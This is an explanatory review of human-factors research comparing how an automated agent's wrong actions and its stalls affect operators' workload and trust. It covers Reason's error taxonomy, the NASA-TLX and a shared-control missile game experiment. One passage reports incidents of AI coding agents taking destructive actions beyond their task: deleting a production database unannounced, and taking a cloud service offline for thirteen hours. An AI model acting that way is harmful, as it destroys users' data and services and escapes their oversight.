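# Agent Mistakes and Agent Lapses: Effects on Human Operators' Workload and Trust

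## What mistakes and lapses are, and how workload and trust are measured

An automated agent is a software program, robot or vehicle that performs a task for a person or alongside one. Its operator is the person who works with it, supervises it and can take control from it. An agent makes a mistake when it pursues the wrong target, object or goal. It has a lapse when it stops, freezes or does not respond. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, want to know how much work each kind of failure adds for the operator and how far it lowers the operator's trust in the agent.

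Suppose a nurse operates a robot that carries medicines around a hospital, and sends it to ward 4. On one trip it drives to ward 6 and opens its drawer there. On another it stops in the corridor outside the lift and doesn't respond to commands. Either way, ward 4 has no medicine and the nurse has to deal with it. The failure that takes more effort to put right may not be the one that does more damage to trust, so which is worse for the nurse can depend on which effect is measured. The answer also depends on what a researcher counts as a mistake or a lapse, and on the questionnaire, bet or stopwatch used to measure effort and trust.

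### Reason's division of human error

The vocabulary comes from the psychology of human error, mostly from the British psychologist James Reason. *Slips, Mistakes and Violations* (Darby, 2014) retells how he came to the subject. One afternoon in the early 1970s, Reason was making tea when the cat began howling for food, and he spooned cat food into the teapot. He calls this kind of error, in which a sound plan is carried out wrongly, a slip.

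Reason's *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* sorts errors by intention. An involuntary movement is not an error, because the person did not mean to act. If the person meant to act but the actions did not go as planned, the error is a slip or a lapse. If the actions went as planned but missed the goal, the plan was inadequate and the error is a mistake.

These answers correspond to stages in which a person forms a plan, holds the intention in memory until the right moment, carries out the action, and occasionally checks that things are going as intended. Mistakes arise in planning, lapses in storage, and slips in execution. In Reason's medical examples, a physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 makes a slip, and a nurse who delivers a dose late has a lapse. A physician who uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic for a kidney patient makes a mistake, and so does a junior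 doctor who makes no adjustment because they do not know that kidney patients need one.

An omission is an action left undone, which is not quite the same as a lapse. Reason points out that an omission can begin at any stage: the planner may never see the need for the action, the intention may fade from memory, the action may drop out of the sequence during execution, or the check meant to catch the gap may miss it. Because omissions can arise in so many ways, Reason expects them to be the most common errors.

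### From people to agents

Marinaccio and colleagues applied this division to automation. Daronnat (2021) describes their scheme in *Factors influencing Trust, Reliance, Performance and Cognitive Workload in Human-Agent Collaboration*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Strathclyde. Slips become errors of commission, in which the agent carries out an intended action wrongly, and lapses become errors of omission, in which the action does not happen. Mistakes remain errors of planning or judgment, and a further class, violations, covers errors committed on purpose. The scheme also matches each class with a way to repair trust: an apology after a mistake, a denial after a slip or a violation, and whatever suits the context after a lapse. However, its examples are still human errors, such as forgetting to give a medication or prescribing the wrong dose.

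The transfer works reasonably well for mistakes, because an observer who knows a robot's assignment can see that its target is wrong. Lapses are harder to transfer. *What do family physicians consider an error?*, a comparison of definitions used in medicine, reports that Reason tied slips to observable actions and lapses to more internal failures of memory. An operator can't see what is happening inside a stalled robot, so researchers define an agent's lapse by what the operator can see.

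Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, start from the human definition of a lapse, in which the plan is correct at first but is then forgotten. Their participants watched a video of a robot arm that moved towards a bottle, froze for 15 seconds and eventually returned to its resting position. A person was steering the arm by remote control throughout, so no plan had been forgotten. The lapse was defined only by what viewers could observe, which is far from the human definition.

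When applied to robots, "lapse" nearly reverses its meaning, because a human lapse is hidden while a frozen robot is conspicuous. The term also no longer identifies the cause of the failure, which was the point of Reason's scheme. A crashed program, a lost network link, a route planner with no valid route and an emergency stop that worked as designed all look alike to the nurse in the corridor. This limits how much one can borrow from research on people. For example, Marinaccio and colleagues classify a human lapse as a failure of competence if memory failed and a failure of integrity if attention failed, but it is hard to say what that distinction would mean for a stalled delivery robot.

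When the robot arm in the videos threw away a reusable thermos instead of a disposable water bottle, 42% of the participants who saw it thought the robot had done its job. An operator has to know the goal in some detail to recognize a wrong choice.

*Taxonomy of trust relevant failures and mitigation strategies* divides the failures of robots that work with people into design, system, expectation and user failures. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, sees benefits in allowing several definitions to coexist. Reason's terms are still the most useful for comparing a wrong action with no action, as long as "lapse" refers to the agent's visible behaviour and implies nothing about its cause.

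### Four borderline cases

Some failures sit awkwardly between the two terms, and a study's result can depend on where its designers put them.

Suppose the hospital robot reaches ward 4 twenty minutes late. Whether this is a lapse seems to depend more on what the operator sees during the delay than on the lateness itself, although Reason classifies the nurse's late dose as a lapse. If the robot moves slowly along the corridor, it is visibly working, and its slowness is a limit on its ability. If it stands still for ten minutes and then drives on, those ten minutes are a lapse, because the nurse can't know that it will move again. How long a pause must last to count as a lapse will vary with the task. Fifteen seconds was enough for a robot arm picking up a bottle, while on a road two seconds could be too long.

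An agent that keeps switching between targets is harder to classify. Daronnat built one for a game in which a player and an agent share control of a crosshair. It moved back and forth between incoming missiles and never quite reached any of them. Daronnat classed this as a mistake because the fault lies in planning, and *Impact of agents' errors on performance, reliance and trust in human-agent collaboration*, by Daronnat, Azzopardi and Halvey, calls it an error of prioritization. That is right about the stage at which the agent fails, but the result is close to a lapse because the agent hits nothing. It also fits Violette and colleagues' definition of a lapse (a long time without progress towards the goal) fairly well. On balance, Daronnat's label is better, because the agent is plainly active and its trouble is with choosing a target. But unlike the robot that drives to ward 6, this agent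 never settles on a wrong target, so a finding about one kind of mistake may not hold for the other.

If an agent stops to ask a question and the question reaches the operator, the halt is part of the plan and is not a lapse. It may still be a mistake. For example, a robot that stops at every junction to confirm its route is doing what its designers planned, but the plan is bad. If the question goes to an unwatched screen at the nurses' station, a nurse in the corridor finds a stationary robot, and for that nurse the event is a lapse, whatever the robot's log records. A pause can also add to workload without being a failure, because answering takes effort even when the agent was right to ask.

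The last case is the agent that silently skips a step. Suppose the robot should scan a patient's wristband before it opens the drawer, but it opens the drawer without scanning. Reason describes a human equivalent, in which a person comes home, apparently having done everything, and finds the letter they had meant to post on the hall table. *Learning from errors and failure in educational contexts* traces skipped steps both to slips of attention and to lapses of memory. The skipped scan is an omission, so it belongs with the lapses. But if the scan was never in the robot's plan, the failure is strictly a mistake, and the nurse could not tell the difference from the outside. In either case the robot never stops moving, so the operator has nothing to react to, and the failure is most similar to an alarm that stays silent when there is a problem. Evidence about frozen robots is therefore of little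 use for understanding this kind of omission.

### Workload and the NASA Task Load Index

*NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later* (Hart, 2006) defines workload as the burden on the human operator of accomplishing what the task requires. Hart notes that a watch-keeping task with few apparent demands can impose an extremely high workload, partly through boredom.

Researchers usually measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index, or TLX. NASA credits it to Sandra Hart of its Ames Research Center, who developed it in the 1980s as a paper-and-pencil questionnaire. Operators give six ratings during a task or straight after it. The table describes each rating and gives an invented example from a nurse whose robot stalled twice in a shift.

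| Rating | What the operator judges | Ends of the scale | Invented rating (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking the task required | Very low to very high | 70 |
| Physical demand | How much bodily effort the task required | Very low to very high | 20 |
| Temporal demand | How hurried the pace was | Very low to very high | 65 |
| Performance | How well the operator did what was asked | Perfect to failure | 40 |
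| Effort | How hard the operator had to work to do that well | Very low to very high | 60 |
| Frustration | How irritated, stressed or discouraged the operator felt | Very low to very high | 75 |

The three demand ratings concern what the task imposes on a person. HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025) explains that the other three concern the person's interaction with the task. A stalled robot could therefore raise the score either by putting the nurse in a hurry or by annoying them.

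The Raw TLX is the plain mean of the six ratings:

Raw TLX = (70 + 20 + 65 + 40 + 60 + 75) / 6 = 330 / 6 = 55

Hart's original procedure is longer. The operator first compares all fifteen pairs of the six dimensions and picks the one in each pair that matters more to their own idea of workload. Each dimension's weight is the number of times the operator picks it. Suppose the nurse picks mental demand five times, frustration four times, temporal demand three times, effort twice, performance once and physical demand never. The weighted score is then (5 × 70 + 4 × 75 + 3 × 65 + 2 × 60 + 1 × 40 + 0 × 20) / 15 = 1,005 / 15 = 67, which is twelve points higher than the unweighted average of the same ratings.

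Hart reviewed 29 studies that compared raw and weighted scores. The raw version was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in some and equally sensitive in others, and Hart concluded that researchers can use either. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) reports that the two scores often correlate highly, but that the raw mean can differ greatly from the weighted one in specific cases. It is therefore safer to compare raw scores only with other raw scores.

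An average also hides differences among the individual ratings. A second nurse who answered 55 to every question would have the same Raw TLX score as the first, though their shifts were probably very different. Hart considers the separate ratings one of the scale's strengths because they help designers find the source of a workload problem. There is no agreed score above which workload is too high, and ratings also depend on what the person did just before and how much of the scale they use. A score of 55 therefore means little unless it can be compared with another, such as a 45 from the same people doing the same task with a different agent.

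The performance rating runs in a direction that many people do not expect. The form in Inclusive Interaction Lab's *RAW-NASA-TLX Questionnaire* puts "Perfect" at 1 and "Failure" at 20, so a high number means that the operator did badly. The item is about how successful the person was, so people can easily take a high number to mean success. If the nurse had marked 60 to mean "fairly successful" and a researcher had averaged it in without reversing it, the Raw TLX would have been 58 instead of 55.

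The error can be much larger. In an experiment on accurate and inaccurate agents, Daronnat's participants rated their own success at 92 out of 100 with a nearly perfect agent and at 41 with a poor and unpredictable one, so high numbers evidently meant success. The overall scores in the thesis, 38.8 and 69.2, are the plain means of the five ratings it lists there (physical demand is missing), with success left unreversed. Reversing the success rating changes the scores to roughly 22 and 73, which widens the gap between the two agents from 30 points to about 51. The agents' ranking stays the same, but when two conditions are only a few points apart, an unreversed item could change which one scores higher.

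### Trust, perceived reliability and reliance

Daronnat adopts Lee and See's definition of trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Perceived reliability is the narrower belief that the agent will succeed at its task. The nurse may believe that the robot reaches the right ward nine times in ten and still not trust it with a drug when a failed delivery would be dangerous. Reliance is the behaviour of leaving the task to the agent. When a person and an agent share the controls, researchers can measure reliance by timing how long the operator holds them, with longer times indicating less reliance. In research on alarms, reliance has the narrower meaning of holding back while the alarm is silent, and acting when it sounds is called compliance.

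Researchers normally measure trust with questionnaires. In one of the most widely used, the checklist of Jian and colleagues, people rate their agreement with twelve statements on a seven-point scale. Some statements express trust, for example that the system is reliable, and others express distrust, for example that the person is suspicious of what it does. Researchers reverse the scores for the distrust statements, much as with the performance item of the TLX, and then combine all the answers into a single score. Because the statements mention no particular task, researchers have used the checklist in studies of both drones and robots in elderly care. Trust rises and falls while people work, but nobody can fill in twelve items in the middle of a fast task, so researchers usually give the checklist before or after. Some researchers shorten it. Daronnat used seven of the statements at the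 end of each level of the game, and analysed mainly the answers to one, "I can trust the agent".

Violette and colleagues measured perceived reliability through bets. Before each video, participants bet two dollars on either the robot or a fair coin and rated their confidence in the bet from 1 to 5. The rating counts as positive for a bet on the robot and negative for a bet on the coin. A participant who bets on the robot with confidence 4, watches it fail, and then bets on the coin with confidence 3 goes from +4 to −3, a drop of seven points. Betting on the robot implies a belief that its chance of success is at least even, and the risk of losing money gives participants a reason to think before they answer. The method also avoids asking people whether a robot is honest. However, it covers only the next attempt at one task, and participants watching a video have no work to take back from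 the robot.

A person may distrust an agent and still use it. Lee and See observe that trust "guides but does not completely determine" reliance. With a full ward and a twenty-minute round trip to the pharmacy, the nurse may send the robot again despite distrusting it, and watch the corridor. People may also trust an agent but not use it. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article in a patient-safety magazine, notes that people who are confident in their own decisions are less likely to defer to automation. After a lapse, taking over doesn't necessarily indicate distrust, because someone has to do the job of an agent that has frozen.

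Two of Daronnat's experiments suggest that the link between trust in an agent and reliance on it can become weak. In the experiment whose agents differed widely in accuracy, the rank correlation between trust ratings and the time players spent in control was −0.80, meaning that players tended to steer less when they trusted an agent more. The correlation was −0.25 in the game experiment with mistakes, lapses and slips, where the faulty agents were about equally accurate but failed in different ways. Part of that drop may be statistical, since players give similar trust ratings to agents of similar accuracy, which leaves less variation to correlate. Even so, a player's trust in one of these agents poorly predicted how long that player would leave it in charge.

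## Theory: why a stopped agent might demand more work than a wrong one, and why it might not

When an agent fails, its operator must notice the failure, work out what happened, decide what to do, do it, and hand the task back. Mistakes and lapses require effort at different steps, and most arguments about which creates more work each concern a single step.

The steps up to acting follow a model from *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction* (Honig and Oron-Gilad, 2018), which is based on a review of 52 studies. It adapts a model of how people process warnings, since a robot that behaves oddly is in effect giving a warning. Signs of the failure reach a person through a channel such as a light, a sound or the robot's own movement. The person has to turn their attention to these signs and keep it there long enough to understand them. What they understand then mixes with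 what they already believe about the robot. They also need enough motivation to deal with the problem, and they have to choose a response and carry it out. A bottleneck at any stage can hold up the later ones. The model stops at the person's action, but an operator who has taken over from an agent must give the task back at some point, which also takes work.

Suppose the hospital robot stops in the corridor on its way to ward 4 while the nurse is at a bedside. The nurse may notice nothing until the medicine is overdue. When the nurse finds the robot, it is clear that it has stopped but not why. Honig and Oron-Gilad cite research suggesting that even trained roboticists often can't connect a robot's symptoms to their cause. The nurse can wait, restart the robot, call a technician or carry the medicine by hand, and people typically take longer to respond when they have more options.

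If the robot instead opens its drawer on ward 6, a colleague there may phone. The problem is then easy to diagnose, because the robot is plainly on the wrong ward. Most of the work comes afterwards, when someone has to check that nobody on ward 6 has used the medicine and then get it to ward 4.

### Why a lapse might be heavier

A stopped agent leaves the operator with the whole task. After a mistake, some of the agent's work is often still usable. The robot on ward 6, for example, has at least brought the medicine up from the pharmacy, and it can still drive. A stalled robot contributes nothing until it moves again. This difference matters more when the agent was doing a larger share of the work. Losing an aid that helps aim a crosshair adds less work than losing a robot that makes every delivery in the building.

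A stop may also give the operator no cue. Honig and Oron-Gilad's list of events that seize attention involuntarily includes a change in brightness, the start of a movement and the sudden appearance or disappearance of an object. An agent that halts produces a change only at the moment it halts. An operator watching the robot will find the stop conspicuous, but one who looks away for a few seconds may have nothing further to notice.

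In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) measured how long a drone's need for attention can go unnoticed. Twelve people each supervised four simulated military drones in two half-hour sessions. When operators were doing nothing else but had not realized that a drone needed attention, the need went unnoticed for 264 seconds on average. Once they had selected a drone with a problem, they took 82 seconds on average to send it a solution. In one common case, the operator forgot to order an attack and left the drone circling, which is close to a lapse from the operator's point of view, although the operator had caused it. In another, a drone flew on into a dangerous area and nobody redirected it, so long unnoticed intervals also occur when agents are active.

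Even an operator who has noticed the stop may not know whether the agent has failed or is only slow. *High monetary reward rates and caloric rewards decrease temporal persistence* illustrates the same problem with a person who waits fifteen minutes for a bus and then takes a taxi that was available from the start. This can be reasonable if the wait has changed the person's estimate of when the bus will come. In theory, people should give up once they expect to lose more than they gain by waiting longer. The nurse has to make this judgment with very little information. A twenty-minute round trip to the pharmacy is wasted if the robot is about to move, but if it is not, every minute of waiting delays the dose.

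People seem to give a silent agent the benefit of the doubt. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), an AI assistant began its answers after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. About 27%, 66% and 82% of participants said afterwards that they had noticed a delay, and some thought the assistant was thinking during the pause. Participants were no quicker to refresh the page or send a new prompt when the delay was longer. *Hear You in Silence* (2026) likewise notes that silence can seem like deliberation. But these pauses all ended by themselves, so they reveal little about how long people would wait for an agent that never resumes. They do suggest that the first part of a lapse may require hardly any effort from a patient operator, even as the delay to the task grows.

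If the operator does take over, they may not know the current situation at first. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call the work of catching up "context acquisition". A person who switches to a robot's front camera sees what is ahead of it, but must remember or search for what is beside or behind it.

Research on partly automated cars gives some idea of how long it takes to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, cites an earlier analysis of 520 takeover cases in which the average time was 2.72 seconds. The averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and within studies a minority of drivers typically needed much longer than the mean. The review measures takeover time from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate use of the steering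 wheel or brake, so it doesn't include the time the driver needs to regain full control. When an agent stops silently, the operator doesn't get a request. A mistake can also lead to a takeover, but an operator who was following the agent closely enough to catch the error already knows most of what they need.

Finally, the operator has to watch the restart. When the robot moves off again, the nurse doesn't know whether the cause of the stall has gone. The robot may also resume an outdated plan and deliver a second dose of a medicine the nurse has already carried upstairs. Olsen and Goodrich found that people leave a robot alone for less time when they trust its intelligence less, so after a 30-second stop the nurse could end up watching the robot more closely for several minutes. This is the weakest argument that lapses demand more work than mistakes, because a nurse would probably also watch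 a robot that had just gone to the wrong ward.

### Why a mistake might be heavier

Once operators know that an agent sometimes chooses the wrong target, they have to check its correct choices too, because they can't tell in advance which ones are wrong. The more the agent does, the more they have to check. An agent whose only fault is that it stops doesn't create this extra work, because whatever it has finished is right. Operators can check less, which researchers call complacency, but they will then miss some of the errors.

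Checking whether a robot is making progress can also take more than a glance. Olsen and Goodrich describe a robot that quickly closes the distance to its target while driving into a dead end. Its speed and direction look good, but it is losing ground because it will have to back out. To see this, the operator has to know the layout and compare the robot's route with the goal. Checking whether a robot is moving at all is much easier.

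When an operator and an agent share the controls, a wrong agent may also get in the way. A player who wants to shoot the nearest missile has to pull the crosshair back from the one the agent has chosen, perhaps repeatedly. A stopped agent leaves the controls free. This may partly explain why Daronnat and colleagues found that mistakes harmed performance in their missile game more than lapses did.

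Predictability could also matter. Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues (2020) report in *Impact of Agent Reliability and Predictability on Trust* that agents whose behaviour is easier to predict reduce workload. A stopped agent is very easy to predict while the stop lasts. But its operator may not know when the stop will end or when the next one will come, so the advantage probably applies only to work done during the stop.

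Wrong actions may also need undoing, whereas a stopped agent often leaves things as they were. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses 695 reported incidents. In one, Replit's coding agent deleted a company founder's production database, and the founder learned of it only when the deletion was complete. Wang and colleagues argue that what people can see, stop and undo depends on how much an agent completes between points where a person is involved. If the coding agent had needed approval for each command, the founder might have spent only a few seconds reading the deletion command and refusing it.

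Repairs can go wrong too. Honig and Oron-Gilad found no equivalent of a computer's "undo" command for recovering from people's own errors with robots. A nurse who sends the robot to ward 5 while trying to correct its trip to ward 6 has to sort out both errors. On the other hand, some stops also create further problems. A robot that stalls in a lift doorway blocks the lift, and if a program halts halfway through moving a set of files, its user may have to find out which ones it moved.

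The damage from a mistake can continue until somebody notices. In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) studied this in a driving simulator. During each 15-second trial, the automated steering developed a constant error without any alert, and the car began to drift towards the edge of the road. Drivers took over more slowly when the drift was gentler, and also when they had to listen for target letters and count them. Gentle errors leave more time to react, but they also last longer before anyone corrects them. In a task where nothing like a road edge makes the error visible, they might last for a very long time.

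Some of the resulting work falls on people other than the operator. In another of Wang and colleagues' incidents, Amazon's Kiro agent was supposed to fix a bug and instead took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours. A workload questionnaire given to the agent's operator would not have recorded the trouble this caused the service's users, who had never dealt with the agent. Some lapses also cause trouble that such a questionnaire would not record, as when a stalled vehicle holds up a street.

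### An illustrative time account

A example with invented figures shows how the balance between these mechanisms can shift. Suppose one agent works perfectly except for a single stop, during which the operator does the job by hand at the agent's usual pace. A second agent never stops but gets three of its sixty outputs wrong. Its operator checks all sixty and spends 8 seconds fixing each error.

| Invented case | Calculation | Operator's time |
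|---|---|---|
| Stop of 30 seconds | 30 | 30 seconds |
| Stop of 90 seconds | 90 | 90 seconds |
| Three mistakes, each check takes 1 second | 60 × 1 + 3 × 8 | 84 seconds |
| Three mistakes, each check takes 0.2 seconds | 60 × 0.2 + 3 × 8 | 36 seconds |

If each check takes one second, the mistakes take almost three times as much of the operator's time as the 30-second stop. If each check takes 0.2 seconds, the mistakes take 36 seconds, much less than the 90-second stop. The 90-second stop takes more time than the mistakes whenever a check takes less than 1.1 seconds. For the 30-second stop to take more time than the mistakes, a check would have to take less than 0.1 seconds, which is hardly enough time to check anything.

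These sums leave out several ways a lapse takes up the operator's time. If the operator needs 5 seconds to take in the situation and then spends 10 seconds watching the restart, the 30-second stop takes 45 seconds, which is more than the mistakes take when checks are quick. But if the task can wait, the operator can do something else until the agent resumes, and the stop may take almost no time away from other work.

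The comparison also assumes that operators know how their agent fails. An operator who has only seen an agent stop can't be sure that it never chooses wrongly, and may check its outputs anyway. Checking then takes about the same time for both agents. The remaining work is 30 seconds of manual work for the agent that stops and 24 seconds of repairs for the agent that makes mistakes, so lapses demand slightly more work. Much of the argument that mistakes demand more work therefore depends on operators checking the agent that makes mistakes more than the one that stops.

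Seconds of work are only a proxy for felt workload. Olsen and Goodrich argue that most of the effort of dealing with a robot is mental, and that an observer can't easily tell whether a person is concentrating on the robot or daydreaming. Thirty seconds of frantic steering may feel worse than sixty glances spread over half an hour, but the glances could also feel worse, given Hart's point about the demands of keeping watch.

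### Several agents at once

An operator with several agents has to divide their attention, and Olsen and Goodrich offer a way to estimate how many robots one person can handle. Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to bring it back up. The number of robots that one person can operate, which they call fan-out, is

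Fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a robot can run alone for 90 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention, fan-out is 90 / 30 + 1 = 4. While one robot runs alone, the operator has time to attend to three others. If the robot can run alone for only 30 seconds, fan-out is 30 / 30 + 1 = 2.

A lapse fits easily into this formula. In Olsen and Goodrich's simplest example, a robot drives in a given direction until it meets an obstacle, then stops and waits, which ends its neglect time. A mistake is harder to fit in, because a robot heading for the wrong target can keep up a good speed, so its measured neglect time may be long even though nobody can safely leave it alone. Suppose a robot that stalls runs for 90 seconds between stops, the operator can leave a robot that makes mistakes alone for only 30 seconds between checks, and each stop or check takes 30 seconds of the operator's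 time. One person can then operate four of the robots that stall but only two of the robots that make mistakes, and swapping the 90-second and 30-second intervals would reverse these numbers.

Lapses and mistakes also affect different parts of the operator's interaction with robots. Olsen and Goodrich divide this interaction into choosing which robot to attend to, taking in its situation, planning what it should do, and turning the plan into commands. After a lapse, software can make the choice easy by listing idle robots first, although a robot with a broken wheel would then stay at the top permanently. Software that could reliably detect a wrong target could probably have prevented the mistake, so the operator often has to check each robot in turn to find mistakes.

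Fan-out is an upper limit, because it assumes that the operator responds at once. Cummings and Mitchell added the time that a vehicle spends waiting for attention, either in a queue or because the operator hasn't noticed the problem:

Fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

In the first example, an average wait of 60 seconds reduces the number of robots one operator can manage from four to 90 / (30 + 60) + 1 = 2. In their drone experiment, waits lowered the predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped the operator. Most of the waiting time came from problems the operator hadn't noticed. Only three people used each version of the software, so these percentages are rough. The harm from a wait also depends on the failure, because a stopped robot usually loses the time it spends waiting, while a robot with the wrong goal may keep adding to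 the repairs.

Even without waits, four robots that each need 30 seconds in every 120 would keep the operator busy all the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which performance worsened significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. Two of these robots would occupy the operator 50% of the time, well below that limit, and three would occupy the operator 75% of the time, slightly above it.

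Researchers still use such figures for planning. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, restated the formula in terms of activity time and interaction time, and *FleetScape* (2026) uses that form to choose the size of drone fleets. In its pilot studies, a drone needed attention about every 263 seconds, and a manual takeover after a collision warning or lost GPS signal took about 38 seconds. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that one person looking after ten robot arms would be busy 8.5% to 30.8% of the time, depending on the task.

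That seems to leave plenty of room, but *Reverse to Advance* cautions that such averages put no limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times. This is especially relevant to lapses, because a lost network link could stop all ten robots at once and leave an operator who is idle for most of the day with ten tasks to take over. A shared cause can also produce many mistakes, such as when every robot in a hospital has the same outdated map, but then a single correction to the map might deal with most of them.

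### When each failure should be the heavier

A lapse should demand more work than a mistake when the agent was doing most of an urgent task and the stop is long or of unknown length. It should demand even more if the operator was busy elsewhere and received no alert, because they lose time before they notice and have to catch up before they can act. A robot that stalls between floors with an urgent drug during a busy night shift, without alerting anyone, meets all of these conditions.

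Mistakes should demand more work than lapses when an agent produces many outputs that are slow to check, when its wrong actions are hard to reverse, or when it keeps acting on controls that the operator is trying to use. For example, when a software agent makes mistakes while updating hundreds of patient records, a clerk must compare each entry with its source, and a doctor may already have seen a wrong one.

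Announcing a lapse should save the operator more work than announcements can save when the agent makes a mistake it doesn't recognize, because an agent can often report that it has stopped but can't report an error it hasn't detected. The operator wouldn't have to notice the stop and, if the message gave a reliable restart time, could use it to decide whether to wait. But the operator would still have to do the manual work. An agent that stops when it is unsure should therefore save its operator effort only if taking over is less work than checking and repairing its guesses would have been.

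The arguments that lapses demand more work than mistakes are weakest when a stop is short and obvious and the operator is already watching the task with the controls in hand. Such an operator has little to catch up on and can take over at once. Mistakes should then produce the higher workload, unless the manual work during the stop is very demanding.

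## An experiment in shared control: the same agent with three kinds of failure

The missile game from the University of Strathclyde in Glasgow comes close to these last conditions. Its players were already watching the screen and holding a controller when the agent failed, and each failure lasted only 30 seconds. The same people played with an agent that made mistakes and with one that had lapses, and rated their workload after each. No other known experiment measures workload for both kinds of failure side by side. Daronnat and colleagues published it as a five-page conference paper in 2020, and Daronnat's thesis gives a fuller account.

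### The game and its agents

The game is a version of the 1980 arcade game Missile Command. Missiles fall from the top of the screen towards four cities at the bottom. The player steers a crosshair with the controller's stick and presses a button to fire. A shot destroys any missile inside a small circle where it explodes, but it takes time to arrive, so the player has to aim ahead of the missile. The agent steers the crosshair towards missiles by itself but can't fire, and the player can override it at any moment. The crosshair is white when the agent is steering, yellow when the player is, and dark grey when neither is.

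The baseline agent aimed with a small random error and hit about 80% of the missiles, although Daronnat gives 70% in an earlier table. The three faulty agents were copies of it that failed for 30 seconds in one easy level and 30 seconds in one hard level. A session had four one-minute levels, so each faulty agent failed for a quarter of the time. While failing, the mistake agent moved back and forth between missiles without quite reaching any of them, the lapse agent stopped working, and the slip agent aimed so badly that it hit almost nothing.

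Daronnat wanted the agents to differ in how they failed but not in how much they achieved, so the faulty agents first played simulated games without a person. Their hit rates did not differ significantly in the easy levels (p = 0.68) or the hard ones (p = 0.15). A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. A high p-value doesn't prove that the agents were equal, but all three hit almost nothing while they were failing, so their totals were probably close.

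Twenty-four people aged 18 to 40 took part, and most had a university degree. After a short tutorial, they played one session alone and then one with each agent, in an order that varied from person to person. They knew that the agents behaved differently but not how. They rated their trust after every level and their workload after every session.

| Average result | No agent | Baseline | Mistakes | Lapses | Slips |
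|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw TLX (0–100) | 61.38 | 52.81 | 59.82 | 55.03 | 55.92 |
| "I can trust the agent" (0–100) | – | 64.15 | 44.65 | 44.19 | 46.67 |
| "The agent is deceptive" (0–100) | – | 44.96 | 48.50 | 58.96 | 47.46 |
| Share of missiles destroyed | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| F1 score | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Player's control time (seconds per level) | 24.88 | 10.40 | 15.25 | 13.15 | 13.44 |

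On average, then, players found mistakes more work than lapses, while the two failures cost the agent almost exactly the same amount of trust.

The F1 score combines two measures of how well the player and the agent did together. Recall is the share of incoming missiles that they destroyed, and precision is the number of missiles destroyed per shot. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

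With the lapse agent, precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.87, which gives 2 × 0.64 × 0.87 / 1.51 = 0.74. The table lists 0.73, presumably because Daronnat averaged the players' individual scores.

Players got a better F1 score with the lapse agent, which at times stopped working, than with the baseline agent, which never failed. They destroyed slightly fewer missiles but wasted fewer shots. At these rates, destroying 87 missiles out of 100 takes about 136 shots with the lapse agent, and destroying 89 takes about 148 with the baseline agent (precision 0.60). Daronnat suggests that the lapses made players more alert. Another possibility is that people who aim for themselves wait to fire until they are sure, since precision was also high (0.63) when they played alone. The F1 score was significantly lower with the mistake agent than with the lapse agent (p = 0.044).

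### Where the difference in workload came from

Operators' Raw TLX score was 4.79 points higher with the mistake agent than with the lapse agent. The score is the mean of six ratings, so each rating contributes one sixth of its own difference to that gap.

| Rating | Mistakes | Lapses | Difference | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 57.34 | 52.98 | 4.36 | 0.73 |
| Physical demand | 47.42 | 44.05 | 3.37 | 0.56 |
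| Temporal demand | 61.90 | 56.55 | 5.35 | 0.89 |
| Performance | 71.63 | 65.08 | 6.55 | 1.09 |
| Effort | 61.71 | 59.72 | 1.99 | 0.33 |
| Frustration | 58.93 | 51.79 | 7.14 | 1.19 |
| Raw TLX | 59.82 | 55.03 | 4.79 | 4.79 |

All six ratings were higher with the mistake agent, but frustration and performance account for nearly half of the gap, and effort hardly differed. Players seem to have worked about equally hard with both agents, but found the mistake agent more annoying and the game more hurried with it. A designer can learn less about how much attention an operator has left for other work from a difference in frustration than from a difference in mental demand.

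The performance rating is also hard to interpret. A high number means failure on the standard form, but it evidently meant success in Daronnat's experiment on accurate and inaccurate agents. Here players gave their highest rating (71.63) with the mistake agent, with which they destroyed the fewest missiles, and their lowest (58.93) with the baseline agent, which was the best of the agents. This suggests that a high number meant failure this time. But it could also have meant success, because players who save a city despite an unreliable agent might well feel more successful than players whose agent did most of the aiming.

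The published scores are right if high numbers meant failure. If high numbers meant success, the Raw TLX should be 52.6 for mistakes, 51.6 for slips, 50.0 for lapses, 49.8 for the baseline agent and 56.6 for playing alone. The order of the five conditions would stay the same, but the gap between mistakes and lapses would shrink from 4.8 points to 2.6.

Even the larger gap may be due to chance. In an overall test, workload differed between at least some of the sessions (p = 0.01). The only significant difference Daronnat reports between agents is that players had a higher workload with the mistake agent than with the baseline agent (p = 0.0194).

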